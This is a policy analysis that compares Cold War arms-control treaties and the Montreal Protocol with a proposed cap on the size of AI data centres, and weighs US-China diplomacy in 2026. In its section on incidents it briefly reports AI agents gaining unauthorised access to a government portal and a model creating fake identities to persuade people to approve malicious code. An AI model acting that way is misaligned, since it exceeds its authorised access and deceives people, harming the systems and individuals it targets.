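By the late 1970s, 550 American land-based missiles carried three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles typically carried ten. Counting one target for each of the other missiles:

targets = (550 × 3) + (496 × 10) + 664 ≈ 7,300

The number of launchers was still 1,710, but they could attack more than four times as many targets as they could have with one warhead each. A cap on a facility's megawatts has a similar weakness, since owners could increase its computing capacity by installing better chips without using more power.

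This is the clearest historical case of a short delay doing lasting damage. Banning MIRVs would have been easier before either side had tested them, though the two sides might have failed to agree on a ban even if they had met in 1968.

### Ceilings that left room to grow

In November 1974, at Vladivostok, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in outline to limit each side to a combined total of 2,400 launchers and heavy bombers. Up to 1,320 of the launchers could carry multiple independently targetable warheads (MIRVs). The Soviet Union had barely begun to deploy MIRVs, so the 1,320 limit allowed a very large build-up.

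The SALT II treaty of 1979 would have lowered the overall ceiling to 2,250 launchers and bombers by the end of 1981. When the treaty was signed, the Soviet Union had 2,504 and would have had to remove about 10% of them. The United States had 2,283, including bombers in storage, so it could have complied without retiring a working weapon.

A separate limit of 1,200 on missiles with MIRVs was looser. The United States had 1,046 and could have added about 15%, while the Soviet Union had 752 and could have added about 60%. Even so, the treaty met so much opposition in the United States that the Senate never approved it. American Diplomacy's *Jimmy Carter and SALT II* (1996) describes how a contentious debate over the treaty's effect on American security slowed the process.

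Deep cuts in long-range weapons came only with the START treaty of 1991, when the Cold War was ending and the Soviet economy was failing. In 1990, each side had just over 10,000 warheads under the treaty's counting rules, and the treaty required each to cut to 6,000.

### Weapons built to trade away

A bargaining chip is a weapon that a government builds or plans partly to trade away for a concession. If the tactic works, some growth in weapons stocks during talks makes a later agreement more likely. But somebody can also come to want to keep the weapon.

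The British battlecruisers of 1921 are the best example of a cheap bargaining chip. Navy General Board reports a clear consensus among historians that Britain finalised the orders a few weeks before the Washington Naval Conference purely for use in the negotiations. The Treasury never intended to pay for the ships, but their 172,000 tons still counted as part of what Britain gave up.

The evidence from SALT is harder to interpret. Analysts often credit Safeguard, an American system for shooting down incoming missiles, with helping to persuade the Soviet Union to limit such defences. The Arms Control Association's *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization* describes two versions of this argument. One is that the spending convinced the Soviet government that the Americans were serious about competing, and the other is that Safeguard gave the Americans something to trade away. The association finds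 the two somewhat contradictory, since building a weapon can't easily show determination to compete if the builder plans to give it up.

Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, uses Cold War history to argue that the United States should seek bargaining chips again in nuclear talks with Russia and China. Hayes reaches the opposite conclusion in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, arguing that if each side demands equality and also builds extra weapons to trade, the other side will want to match them.

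The history of the long-range cruise missile supports Hayes's argument. Henry Kissinger, then President Nixon's national security adviser, backed the missile in 1973 partly as a bargaining chip for the next round of talks. The Pentagon came to value it and resisted giving it up. Negotiators spent years arguing over how to count it.

A bargaining chip therefore seems to work best before anyone has built it or come to depend on it. An American government could offer to block SpaceX's proposed 6 GW campus in Arizona much more easily than it could shrink Colossus 2. But there is no evidence that any company or government has announced a campus to use as a bargaining chip, and a simpler explanation for private announcements of five or six gigawatts is that companies want the computing.

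### Nuclear tests before a deadline

The best evidence of a rush comes from nuclear testing. On 22 August 1958 President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend tests for a year once negotiations on a ban began. The talks and the moratorium were due to start on 31 October. American scientists carried out at least 13 tests in Nevada in the 15 days before that date, including two on 30 October.

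| Year | American nuclear tests |
|---|---|
| 1957 | 32 |
| 1958 | 77 |
| 1959 and 1960 | 0 |
| 1962 | 96 |

Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Operation Hardtack II* (1997) attributes the jump in 1958 partly to laboratories rushing to test as many designs as possible before the moratorium, and partly to an arms race that was already accelerating. The Soviet Union ended the moratorium in September 1961 with a test series that included the largest explosions ever, and the United States resumed testing within weeks.

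In July 1974 the two countries signed another testing agreement, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which banned underground tests above 150 kilotons. The limit would not apply until 31 March 1976, almost 21 months later. The United States used the interval to carry out tests above the limit, several of them in February and March 1976. Neither country ratified the treaty until 1990, but both announced in 1976 that they would observe it in the meantime, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*.

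The limit was easier to accept because very large tests had lost much of their value. The Soviet diplomat Roland Timerbaev recalled in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* (2007) that MIRVs had greatly reduced the need for such tests. MIRVs let a missile carry several smaller warheads instead of one huge one.

If a facility cap were delayed by a similar 21 months, an owner building at the recent pace of Colossus 2 could add 1,900 MW in that time, which is more than any site has today.

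### A limit agreed before most of the weapons existed

A ceiling above existing stocks can still be useful. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed alongside the Interim Agreement in 1972, allowed each 200 interceptors, later reduced to 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)*. When they signed it, the Soviet Union had 64 launchers around Moscow and the United States had no finished site.

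The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty didn't require either side to dismantle working defences, but it ruled out much larger plans. In 1969 the American government had proposed Safeguard missile defences at up to 12 sites. It completed one, in North Dakota, and soon closed it because it wasn't worth the cost. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty came at a good moment, when both governments knew enough about missile defences to see what a race would cost but neither had built many. Both also doubted how well the defences worked. *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), from Kissinger's office, warned officials to expect complaints that the treaty would leave America with a "worthless ICBM defense".

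A facility cap of 2,000 MW would resemble the ABM limit. It would leave every working site alone and block the campuses of 5,000 MW or more that companies have announced but not built. But these companies have far fewer doubts about the value of their planned campuses than the United States and the Soviet Union had about missile defenses.

### The Montreal Protocol and its baseline year

The 1987 Montreal Protocol may be the most useful precedent for timing, although it isn't an arms treaty. It limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosols. The first limits froze each industrialised country's production and consumption at roughly its 1986 level from mid-1989, then cut consumption by 20% from 1993 and by half from 1998.

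Formal talks on the Montreal Protocol began in December 1986, when the baseline year for its limits was almost over. World output of the two main CFCs rose by several percent in 1987, but this didn't raise any country's limit.

Governments made an exception for some unfinished factories. Under the *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (2018), a country could add a new plant's output to its 1986 figure only if it met several conditions:

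- The plant was under construction or under contract before 16 September 1987, the day governments signed the protocol.
- National legislation had provided for it before 1 January 1987.
- Builders finished it by the end of 1990.

The exception mainly helped the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan already included such plants. A country couldn't qualify by signing a contract in the last months of the talks, because its legislation had to predate those months.

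The limits then became much stricter. In 1990, governments meeting in London agreed to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date up to 1996. UNEP's *Annex I* (1990) records that they based the London decision on the protocol's required assessments of the evidence. According to the EPA, such adjustments apply automatically to every country that has ratified the protocol, so governments didn't have to negotiate and ratify a new treaty each time.

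Developing countries got a later baseline, the average of their consumption in 1995–97. China's use of CFCs grew quickly before then, although demand for refrigerators would have pushed it up anyway. Developing countries had to stop using almost all CFCs by 2010.

A facility cap could copy the Montreal Protocol's automatic adjustments, which would help governments lower the cap as training methods improve. They would have to act much faster than the Montreal parties, who first tightened their limits after three years, because the computing needed for a given level of AI ability falls by a factor of three each year.

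### What separates a build-up from a cut

Parties are most likely to rush when they know the deadline and can keep the benefits of acting before it. The countries that tested nuclear weapons just before the 1958 moratorium kept everything they had learned. SALT I counted unfinished silos, which gave the parties a similar but weaker incentive to rush. But on the first day of the Washington Naval Conference, Hughes named the ships to be scrapped, so starting another one would have wasted money.

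Negotiators tend to set ceilings above existing stocks when both sides have weapons programmes they want to protect. Such a ceiling can still be valuable if it is well below what the parties would otherwise build, as the ceiling on missile defences was. The MIRV ceiling in SALT II was closer to what the parties already planned to build.

Deep cuts are more likely when owners have their own reasons to give something up. Governments with navies needed to save money in 1922, as did the Soviet Union by 1991, and chemical companies could sell substitutes for CFCs. Without these incentives, the treaties would not have gone as far.

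These are only a few cases, and all ended in an agreement or at least a pause. Failed negotiations would probably include more examples of stocks that grew until a limit was no longer practical. We can therefore use these cases to understand how delay works, but not to estimate how often it ruins a treaty.

### How AI sites differ from weapons

The governments that signed past treaties owned the battleships and missiles they gave up, but most large AI sites belong to companies. Governments would be giving up somebody else's property and might have to compensate the owners. The companies could also sue, lobby or move a project to a country outside the treaty, which a navy couldn't do.

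The sites also earn money, so closing half a campus would cost its owner revenue. Battleships were a yearly expense, and governments saved money by scrapping them. That motive, which was behind the most successful naval cuts, is mostly missing for AI sites unless AI stops paying for itself.

CFC factories are a closer match to large AI sites than weapons stocks are, in that they were mainly private and profitable. Their owners could switch to other chemicals, and doing so removed much of the harm. The owner of an oversized AI campus could switch to several smaller ones, but they would hold the same chips.

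AI hardware ages much faster than warships. The Washington treaty (UK Foreign Office, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States*, 1924) generally let navies replace a capital ship only when it was 20 years old. The financial life of AI chips is closer to six years. Governments could therefore let owners keep their existing chips but forbid them to replace any above the cap. About four-fifths of Colossus 2's capacity started up in 2026, so most of the excess would reach six years old in 2032.

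Such a rule would avoid destroying useful equipment, and it would make a late cap less costly than a late limit on battleships. But it would leave oversized sites running for years, during the period that advocates of an early cap worry about most. Owners who couldn't buy replacements might keep using their old chips for well over six years.

Another difference is that companies would build large sites even if nobody had proposed a treaty, so growth during talks would be poor evidence that the talks caused it. Analysts could look for a rush to build by comparing new construction with projections made before the talks, such as Epoch AI's, although higher demand could also push construction above those projections. It is similarly hard to tell whether talks caused the Soviet build-up. In both cases the motive matters less than it might seem, because a silo or a campus is just as hard to remove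 whatever its owner's reason for building it.

AI sites are also growing much faster than weapons stocks did. Soviet launchers increased about 1.6-fold during the two and a half years of SALT I. In the same time, the computing capacity of the largest AI site would grow 20-fold at its past rate, or about 3.5-fold if companies finished only what they are building now. Even during a conference as short as Washington's, capacity would grow by about a third at the past rate, so negotiators should not keep raising the limit to match the sites as they grow.

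### Setting the date before the talks

A baseline date prevents a rush only if owners can't do anything to qualify after they hear about it. Hughes therefore proposed that navies could finish smaller warships only if they had started building them by 11 November 1921, the day before his speech. Negotiators dropped the rule along with his limits on total cruiser tonnage, but the idea is easy to reuse.

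The rule for unfinished sites would matter as much as the baseline date. The table compares three approaches, each with the cap set at the size of the largest qualifying site and a baseline date of 1 December 2026.

| What counts | Closest precedent | Resulting cap (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity already running | Montreal's 1986 baseline | 1.5 million |
| Unfinished capacity too, if running by the end of 2027 | Montreal's exception for new plants | 2.3 million |
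| All unfinished capacity | SALT I | 5.2 million |

The SALT approach would allow a site about 3.5 times as large as any that exists today. The Montreal exception would be a reasonable compromise because it would protect investors whose sites were nearly finished without approving every building a company has planned. Its deadline would need to be strict, since moving it to the end of 2028 would raise the cap to 5.1 million.

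Governments would also have to define when construction starts. A navy could show that it had laid a ship's keel, but a company might cheaply clear land for a huge campus and claim that the whole project was under way. Negotiators could require finished foundations, signed chip orders and a power supply, all dated before the announcement. Satellite images would help inspectors check the foundations, but they would need company records for the rest.

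## Whether larger sites make a cap harder or easier to agree

During 2026 the largest site tripled in computing capacity, and the United States and China began a new dialogue about the risks of AI. The growth of the sites may have had little to do with the talks, since models also became more capable that year, AI agents attacked outside systems, and the heads of leading AI companies asked to slow down. The timing therefore may not show that bigger sites bring a cap closer.

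### What the two governments agreed in 2026

During Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the US and China agreed on a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions, including the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The two versions are almost identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese one uses "AI".

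Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has explained which incidents would be serious enough to justify using the incident channel, or what each side would have to tell the other.

*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that he expected the US and China to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release. The dialogue includes no commitment to slow AI development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026).

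Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Xinhua's Russian-language account. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) describes a broader agreement on safety, but Bessent's account doesn't include one.

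Neither government has announced any discussion of limiting computing or the size of sites. Their agreement resembles the joint declaration at the start of MIRI's staged plan, but lacks the chip tracking that should accompany it. They could exchange testing methods for years without either learning where the other's data centres are.

Observers had expected roughly this. Shortly before the September summit, Campbell thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw an opening for cooperation on the most dangerous risks (*The Narrow Path to a Xi-Trump AI Deal*, 2026). Gewirtz and Sheehan also thought neither country was ready to slow down (*How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, 2026).

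The military agreement has a precedent from when sites were much smaller, so that kind of agreement evidently doesn't require gigawatt campuses. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. The largest AI site then had about 100,000 H100-equivalents, a fifteenth of Colossus 2's present capacity.

### Large sites as national assets

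Larger sites could make a cap harder to agree on if governments come to see them as part of their national strength. A president who sees a site as a strategic asset is unlikely to shrink it or let foreign inspectors in.

American officials talk about AI in these terms. In September Bessent warned that "nothing else would matter" if China won the AI race (Gonzalez 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). That month House Speaker Mike Johnson said that a moratorium on AI development would make America lose its competitive edge. When Trump agreed to the incident channel, he said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

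But the administration had this attitude before any site reached a gigawatt. In January 2025 Trump announced OpenAI's Stargate project at the White House, with a planned investment of up to $500 billion. The largest site has grown about 15-fold since then, and the administration's enthusiasm seems about the same. Its officials also talk mainly about who has the best AI and rarely mention the size of anyone's campus. They would presumably be just as alarmed if a Chinese company built an equally good model on a site half the size.

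Size could matter more if the armed forces came to depend on a few very large campuses. The government might then keep inspectors out to protect military secrets, even if it did not object to the cap itself.

### China and permanent second place

The other argument that growth makes agreement harder starts from the American lead. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that China won't accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. They propose that the United States be ready to threaten "throttling" to get a deal that binds both countries. The subtitle, *Trade Throttling for Pacing*, suggests that the United States would give up the throttling if China agreed to slow down. The most obvious way to throttle China would be to restrict its access to AI chips and to computing that its companies rent abroad.

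Goldstein and Salib's argument is about the pace of AI development, so whether it applies to a facility cap depends on how governments write the cap. The table compares Colossus 2 with Alibaba's campus in Zhangbei, one of the largest Chinese sites with a published estimate. The figures for the uniform caps assume that China could get enough chips to fill a site to the limit.

| Rule | Largest American site (H100-equivalents) | Largest Chinese site (H100-equivalents) | American lead |
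|---|---|---|---|
| Every site frozen at its present size | 1,475,000 | 130,000 | 11 times |
| Uniform cap at Colossus 2's present size | 1,475,000 | 1,475,000 | None |
| Uniform cap of 500,000 H100-equivalents | 500,000 | 500,000 | None |
| Uniform cap of 500 MW, present chips | 590,000 | 240,000 | 2.5 times |

A freeze is the kind of deal that Goldstein and Salib expect China to reject, and it becomes more unequal the longer American sites keep pulling ahead.

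Unlike a freeze, a uniform cap in H100-equivalents would mainly restrict the United States. China could almost quadruple its Zhangbei campus under a cap of 500,000, while SpaceXAI would have to give up two-thirds of Colossus 2. As American sites grow, such a cap would require larger cuts from the United States and still none from China. Growth therefore makes both kinds of cap harder to agree, because China becomes more likely to refuse a freeze and the United States more likely to refuse a uniform cap.

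Even a uniform cap wouldn't make the two countries equal, because it wouldn't limit the total number of chips each country has. Chinese companies had less than 8% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. Filling one site with 500,000 H100-equivalents would take more than half of Huawei's AI chip output for 2026. Chinese negotiators might reasonably object that permission to build a site that large is of little use if they can't fill it.

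The proposed exchange, in which the United States would relax its chip controls in return for a cap and inspections, could help here. China could build sites as large as the cap allowed, and American negotiators would know that no Chinese site could legally be larger.

Events since October have been discouraging for this idea. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing. That could have started a bargain, but Bessent presented the restrictions as a way to protect America's lead, and there is no sign that he offered to lift them in return for slower development. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the chip dispute was still unresolved after the summit.

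The threat to withhold chips may also be weaker than it looks. The H200 is the best Nvidia chip that Chinese companies can buy with a licence, but Bessent said they had ordered few of them because China was trying to build up its own chip industry. Limits on rented computing probably hurt more, since Chinese companies rent chips that they can't import.

A threat could also confirm what some people in China already suspect. In September, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, cited Chinese experts who saw both sides of the American debate about slowing AI as attempts to contain China. The experts called for more coordination between major economies instead.

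For the exchange to work, the United States would have to enforce its controls strictly enough to worry China while remaining willing to trade them away. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group treats a transactional approach to China and strict enforcement as alternatives, and thinks a middle path is more likely than either. That path might give China neither a strong reason to make a deal nor much confidence that the United States would keep one.

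A widening gap has not clearly made China less willing to talk. Its leaders and state media dismissed the September calls for a slowdown as fearmongering, but by the end of the month the leaders had agreed to the dialogue. Since then Xi has sounded more interested in joint limits on AI risks than Trump has. That may be because China gives up little by talking, and neither leader has had to respond to an actual cap.

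### Whether bigger sites are easier to inspect

By MIRI's estimate, the largest AI site became big enough for intelligence services to find years ago, so making Colossus 2 four times bigger would add almost nothing to its visibility. Advocates of a cap can point out that a gigawatt campus is impossible to hide, which should make agreement easier because each government could check that the other was complying. But further growth adds little to this advantage, because smaller sites can be found too.

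Inspections would be easier if more of the world's chips were in fewer places, but that isn't happening, at least among known sites. The eight sites above 500,000 H100-equivalents hold about 6.6 million in total, or 13% of the world's stock. By the start of 2029, 27 known sites should be above that level, with a total of about 40 million. If chip sales keep growing at their recent rate, that will be 12% of the stock. The true shares are probably higher, since Epoch AI's database is incomplete. Still, inspectors would have more sites to visit without clearly covering a larger share of the chips.

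Inspecting 27 sites is still a small job by the standards of arms control. Verification may well become a problem once governments discuss a limit, particularly if they want to count chips or see what the chips are being used for. So far the two countries haven't got far enough for verification to delay them.

### Opposition from the neighbours

Public opposition seems to be the strongest reason to expect that larger sites will make a cap easier to agree. Bigger campuses need more power, land and sometimes water, and they attract more attention. In the poll that Roytburg cited, most Americans, including most Republicans, opposed a new data centre in their community. The House of Representatives voted 417 to 3 for the Ratepayer Protection Act.

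Some governments have gone further and temporarily stopped new projects. St. Charles, Missouri, imposed a one-year moratorium on new data centres in August 2025. Even Texas, which is much friendlier to the industry, paused new grid connections for its audit. Senator Bernie Sanders called in December 2025 for a national moratorium on building AI data centres. Congress hasn't enacted one, and Johnson's remarks suggest the House leadership would resist it.

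Most of this opposition is about something other than the danger of AI, and companies can often deal with it without building less computing capacity:

- **Electricity bills:** A company can pay for its own power plants and grid connections. The Ratepayer Protection Act is about who bears these costs, and a campus of any size could meet that concern.
- **Water:** An owner can choose a cooling system that evaporates less of it, usually at the cost of more electricity.
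- **Noise and air pollution:** An owner can replace gas turbines with grid power, or move them further from houses.
- **Land and traffic:** A developer can look for a more remote site.

Concern about bills can coexist with enthusiasm for large sites. The Trump White House lists both a Ratepayer Protection Pledge and leading the world in AI among its main initiatives.

Local victories can also move construction without reducing it. In August 2025 the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously rejected Project Blue, a large data-centre development, partly because of its water use. The developer then pursued the project outside the city, with a cooling system that would need much less water. Two months later Microsoft dropped a planned data centre in Caledonia, Wisconsin, after residents objected, but it continued to expand its Fairwater campus in nearby Mount Pleasant. Opposition to the new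 site may have encouraged the company to enlarge the existing one.

Opposition could also push companies to build abroad. Epoch AI projected in June that Stargate UAE would have almost as much computing capacity in January 2028 as the largest American site. If American towns turned away enough projects, the next record site could be in the Gulf. The gap ratio would be the same, but a treaty between the United States and China would no longer cover the largest site unless its host country also joined.

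If companies instead split their projects into smaller, linked campuses, the gap ratio would fall without a treaty, but this would reassure only people who worry about size for its own sake.

Some of the opposition to data centres could still turn into support for a cap. Sanders wanted a moratorium partly to give democratic institutions time to catch up with AI, which is a reason to limit computing as well as its local effects. A politician who fears falling behind China but whose voters dislike data centres might also favour an international cap, since it would slow Chinese sites too. But I haven't seen evidence of a coalition for a cap on these grounds, and a uniform cap in H100-equivalents would let most Chinese builders carry on for years.

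The 9 December vote in Arizona on SpaceX's proposed Colossus 3 will be a useful case. A rejection would matter more for a cap if the objectors said the campus was too powerful than if they said it would use too much groundwater.

### Incidents and the call to slow down

AI incidents are much more clearly connected to the year's diplomacy. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to an Australian government portal in June, and in August it emerged that an Anthropic model had created fake identities and contacted real people to persuade them to approve malicious code. The attack on Hugging Face came between the two. The researcher Jacob Coxon then resigned from Anthropic and publicly accused AI companies of gambling with people's lives.

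In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called for a slower pace of development. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh 2026) reports that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed by that night. Two days before the essay, Jensen Huang, who then ran Nvidia, had come out against slowing down. Less than two weeks after the essay, the United States and China agreed to the incident channel.

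The timing doesn't prove that the incidents caused the agreement, since summits take months to plan and the two governments might have announced an AI dialogue anyway. But officials chose a measure that fits the incidents closely. Before the summit, economic officials discussed early warnings of AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. A government worried mainly about very large sites would have asked for different information, such as their locations and capacities.

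The domestic response followed the same pattern. The White House's voluntary accord with AI companies covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). These measures manage what models do, and the companies can adopt all of them while building the largest sites in the world.

More ambitious proposals also tend not to cap site size. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Neither the United States nor China has adopted such a ban. If they did, they might enforce it by limiting training, as MIRI proposes, and let large sites keep operating under inspection.

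Incidents therefore make some kind of agreement more likely, but not necessarily a facility cap. An incident would make a cap more likely only if people saw site size as part of the problem. One that involved a huge training run at a record-size campus could persuade them, but one involving a few hundred agents probably wouldn't, because those agents could run on a small part of any large data centre.

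### Size, time and capability

All three have increased together, so it is hard to tell which one caused any political change. The table gives a judgement about each effect.

| Effect | What it mainly depends on | Effect on agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Owners and lenders have more to lose | Site size and total investment | Harder |
| Governments treat AI as a national asset | AI capability | Harder |
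| China objects to a freeze | Size of American sites relative to Chinese ones | Harder |
| The United States objects to a uniform cap | Size of American sites relative to Chinese ones | Harder |
| Neighbours object to campuses | Site size and number of sites | Slightly easier, or no change |
| Inspectors can find the sites | Site size, but only for much smaller sites | No further change |
| Incidents alarm governments and companies | AI capability | Easier, but not specifically for a size cap |
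| Officials get used to talking about AI | Elapsed time | Slightly easier |

On this evidence, growth in the sites makes a cap somewhat harder to agree. The main thing making a cap easier to agree is rising AI capability, which could continue even if the sites stopped growing. Someone who expects a frightening incident to produce a treaty therefore has no reason to want larger sites in the meantime.

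Delay also changes who is negotiating. A new American president will take office in January 2029 and might be more or less open to a cap. By then many more sites will probably exceed any strict cap, so even a sympathetic president would face a harder task.

The construction schedule offers an unusual chance to separate these effects. Once Colossus 2's third building is complete in early 2027, no known site is due to overtake it in computing until late that year, or in power until May 2028. If support for a cap changes sharply during that period, growth in the largest site is probably not the reason. If support changes soon after Microsoft's Wisconsin campus doubles the computing record in 2028, without a new incident or a notably better model, size would be a more plausible cause.

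Several other observations would help:

- If residents drop their objections once a company pays for its power and uses less water, their opposition won't do much for a treaty. If they still object, or start to mention what the chips are for, it might.
- If China turns down a uniform cap that leaves its sites plenty of room to grow, fear of permanent second place at the level of single sites can't be the main obstacle. Total computing, inspections or distrust would be more likely explanations.
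- If a serious incident involves a model running on a modest site and governments still respond by limiting large ones, capability is driving the politics and size is only a convenient thing to regulate.
- If the US government starts to classify information about particular campuses or keep outside inspectors away from them, the sites are becoming national assets in a practical sense.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Tariffs are likely to take up much of the meeting, but an agreement to exchange even basic figures on large data centres would be the first sign that the two governments were discussing site size.
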